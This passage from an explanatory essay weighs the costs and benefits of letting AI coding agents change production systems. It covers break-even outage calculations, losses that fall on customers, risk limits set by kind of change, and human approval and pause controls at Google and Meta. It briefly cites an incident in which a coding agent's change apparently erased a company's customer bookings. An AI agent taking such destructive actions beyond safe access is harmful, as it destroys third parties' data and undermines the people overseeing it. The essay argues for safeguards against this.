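Some harms don't belong in the break-even formula. If a hospital priced the permanent loss of a patient's records at $1 million, the loss would be acceptable under the formula whenever the agents' other changes saved more than that. It is better to cap the probability of such a loss, but the cap has to be extremely low. A hospital that makes 100,000 changes a year would need a risk below 1 in 10 million per change to keep the yearly chance of a loss below 1%. By the rule of three, the agents would have to make 30 million changes without a loss to show, with 95% confidence, that they were that safe.

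Since no realistic track record can prove this, the hospital has to prevent the harm or make it reversible. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access a task needs, letting them preview an action's effect, and building tools that can't take down production no matter who uses them. Narrower access or a delay before deletion would have protected PocketOS better than a lower average outage rate.

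A team can lower its outage rate by making the wrong decision. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. One stops some profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate the second fault. That shutdown would count as an outage, but leaving the service up while it leaked data would not.

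Legal duties can also restrict automation, regardless of what it saves. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires companies listed in the US to maintain and assess controls over their financial reporting. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's RADAR can't approve human-written changes to code within the Act's scope, however low their predicted risk. This restriction is Meta's way of complying, and the Act doesn't set a maximum outage rate. But the Act makes the company answerable for its controls, so a good outage record alone wouldn't justify removing human approval.

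Laws on banking, health care and emergency services can impose duties that a company has to meet before it compares costs. Fong-Jones concedes that Honeycomb's approach won't transfer to a bank's business systems, because it depends on a culture that regulated companies don't have. A company can, however, include contractual penalties in the cost of an outage. Google, for example, might promise business customers 99.9% availability and pay a penalty if it falls short.

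### Who pays for the extra failures

Some engineers think more failures can be acceptable in exchange for more output. The Agile Admin's *DORA AI Coding Report Breakdown* argues that companies gave up on bug-free code long ago and that shipping more with some extra failures is "a net financial win". It compares this to companies' decisions not to pay for backup systems in a second region because an occasional outage costs less.

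There is a good case for this view. Google similarly argues that extreme reliability slows down new features and raises their cost. Someone using a phone that works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service is available 99.99% or 99.999%. Users may also gain more from a useful new feature than they lose from a few minutes of downtime.

The company collects the savings from automation, while other people bear much of the losses from outages. Google acknowledges that an outage of its business software is also an outage for every company that depends on it, but its worked example of a cost-benefit calculation leaves out those companies' losses. In that example, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% for a service with $1 million in revenue is worth $900, which is only the revenue from the additional successful requests.

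Counting losses outside the company can greatly lower the outage rate at which automation stops being worthwhile. Suppose automation saves the company $200 per change, and an outage costs the company $100,000 and its customers $900,000. The company breaks even if automation raises the chance of an outage by 0.2 percentage points per change, but with customers' losses included, the break-even increase is 0.02 points. At an increase of 0.1 points, the company gains an average of $100 per change while its customers lose $900.

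Customers can accept that risk if they know about it and get something in return, such as a lower price. Google lets its internal teams choose between a fast version of a storage system and a less reliable one that costs perhaps 10% to 50% as much. But third parties usually have no such choice. The people whose rental bookings with PocketOS's customers disappeared hadn't chosen PocketOS, its coding agent or its hosting company.

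The "net financial win" argument is therefore reasonable for a service whose owner or informed customers bear most of the losses, but poor for hospitals, payments or widely used infrastructure. In those cases, the company should include other people's losses in its formula even if it will never have to pay for them. Accepting more outages may also be unnecessary, since Intercom reports less downtime from faulty code changes even as it doubled its deployments.

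### Different limits for different changes

A company needs separate limits for different kinds of change, because the cost of an outage varies much more than the saving. If every change saves $200, the break-even limits might be:

| Part of the service | Average cost of an outage | Acceptable extra outages per thousand changes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | $2,000 | 100 |
| Product recommendations | $20,000 | 10 |
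| Checkout | $1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| Permanent deletion of customer records | Not priced | Covered by a separate cap |

For internal reports, the team would probably run out of time for repairs before it reached 100 extra outages per thousand changes. For the checkout, the company might never have enough data to show that its agents meet the limit. A single limit based on the average cost would be too strict for the reports and far too loose for the checkout.

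Meta sets different risk thresholds for changes from different sources. It can also pause one type of automated task after an incident and leave the others running. It blocks RACER task types with "test" in their names from landing automatically, because a faulty change to the tests could weaken a check on everything else.

The main reason to restrict automation before abandoning it is that some kinds of change cause outages more often than others. Suppose agents make 3,000 changes a month and cause three 30-minute outages, which exceeds the 43.2-minute budget. If 300 of those changes are to configuration and cause two of the outages, returning configuration work to people keeps 90% of the changes automated and cuts the agents' downtime to 30 minutes, though people's configuration changes may also cause downtime.

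Companies can also keep using an agent but limit what it does alone. At Google, agents that respond to incidents start by proposing repairs for a person to approve. They can make certain repairs alone only after performing well against answers that human experts have checked. If the risk looks unusually high, the system sends the request to a person. Engineers can also pause every agent at once. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the head of its reliability teams says agents can investigate fairly freely, but a person should stay involved when they change production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agents already making minor repairs alone.

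These agents repair services rather than write ordinary features, but the same approach works for code. Amazon's plan after its March outages was broadly similar. It added friction to the most critical deployments but didn't ban AI tools.

The cost of restrictions also determines when a company should give up on a particular kind of automation. If agents save $200 per change but add 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a $100,000 outage, the company loses $100 per change on average. An extra human review that halved the added risk would reduce the expected outage cost from $300 to $150. At $40 per review, the company gains $10 per change and should keep the agents. At $60, it loses $10, and people should do that work unless the company can find a cheaper safeguard.
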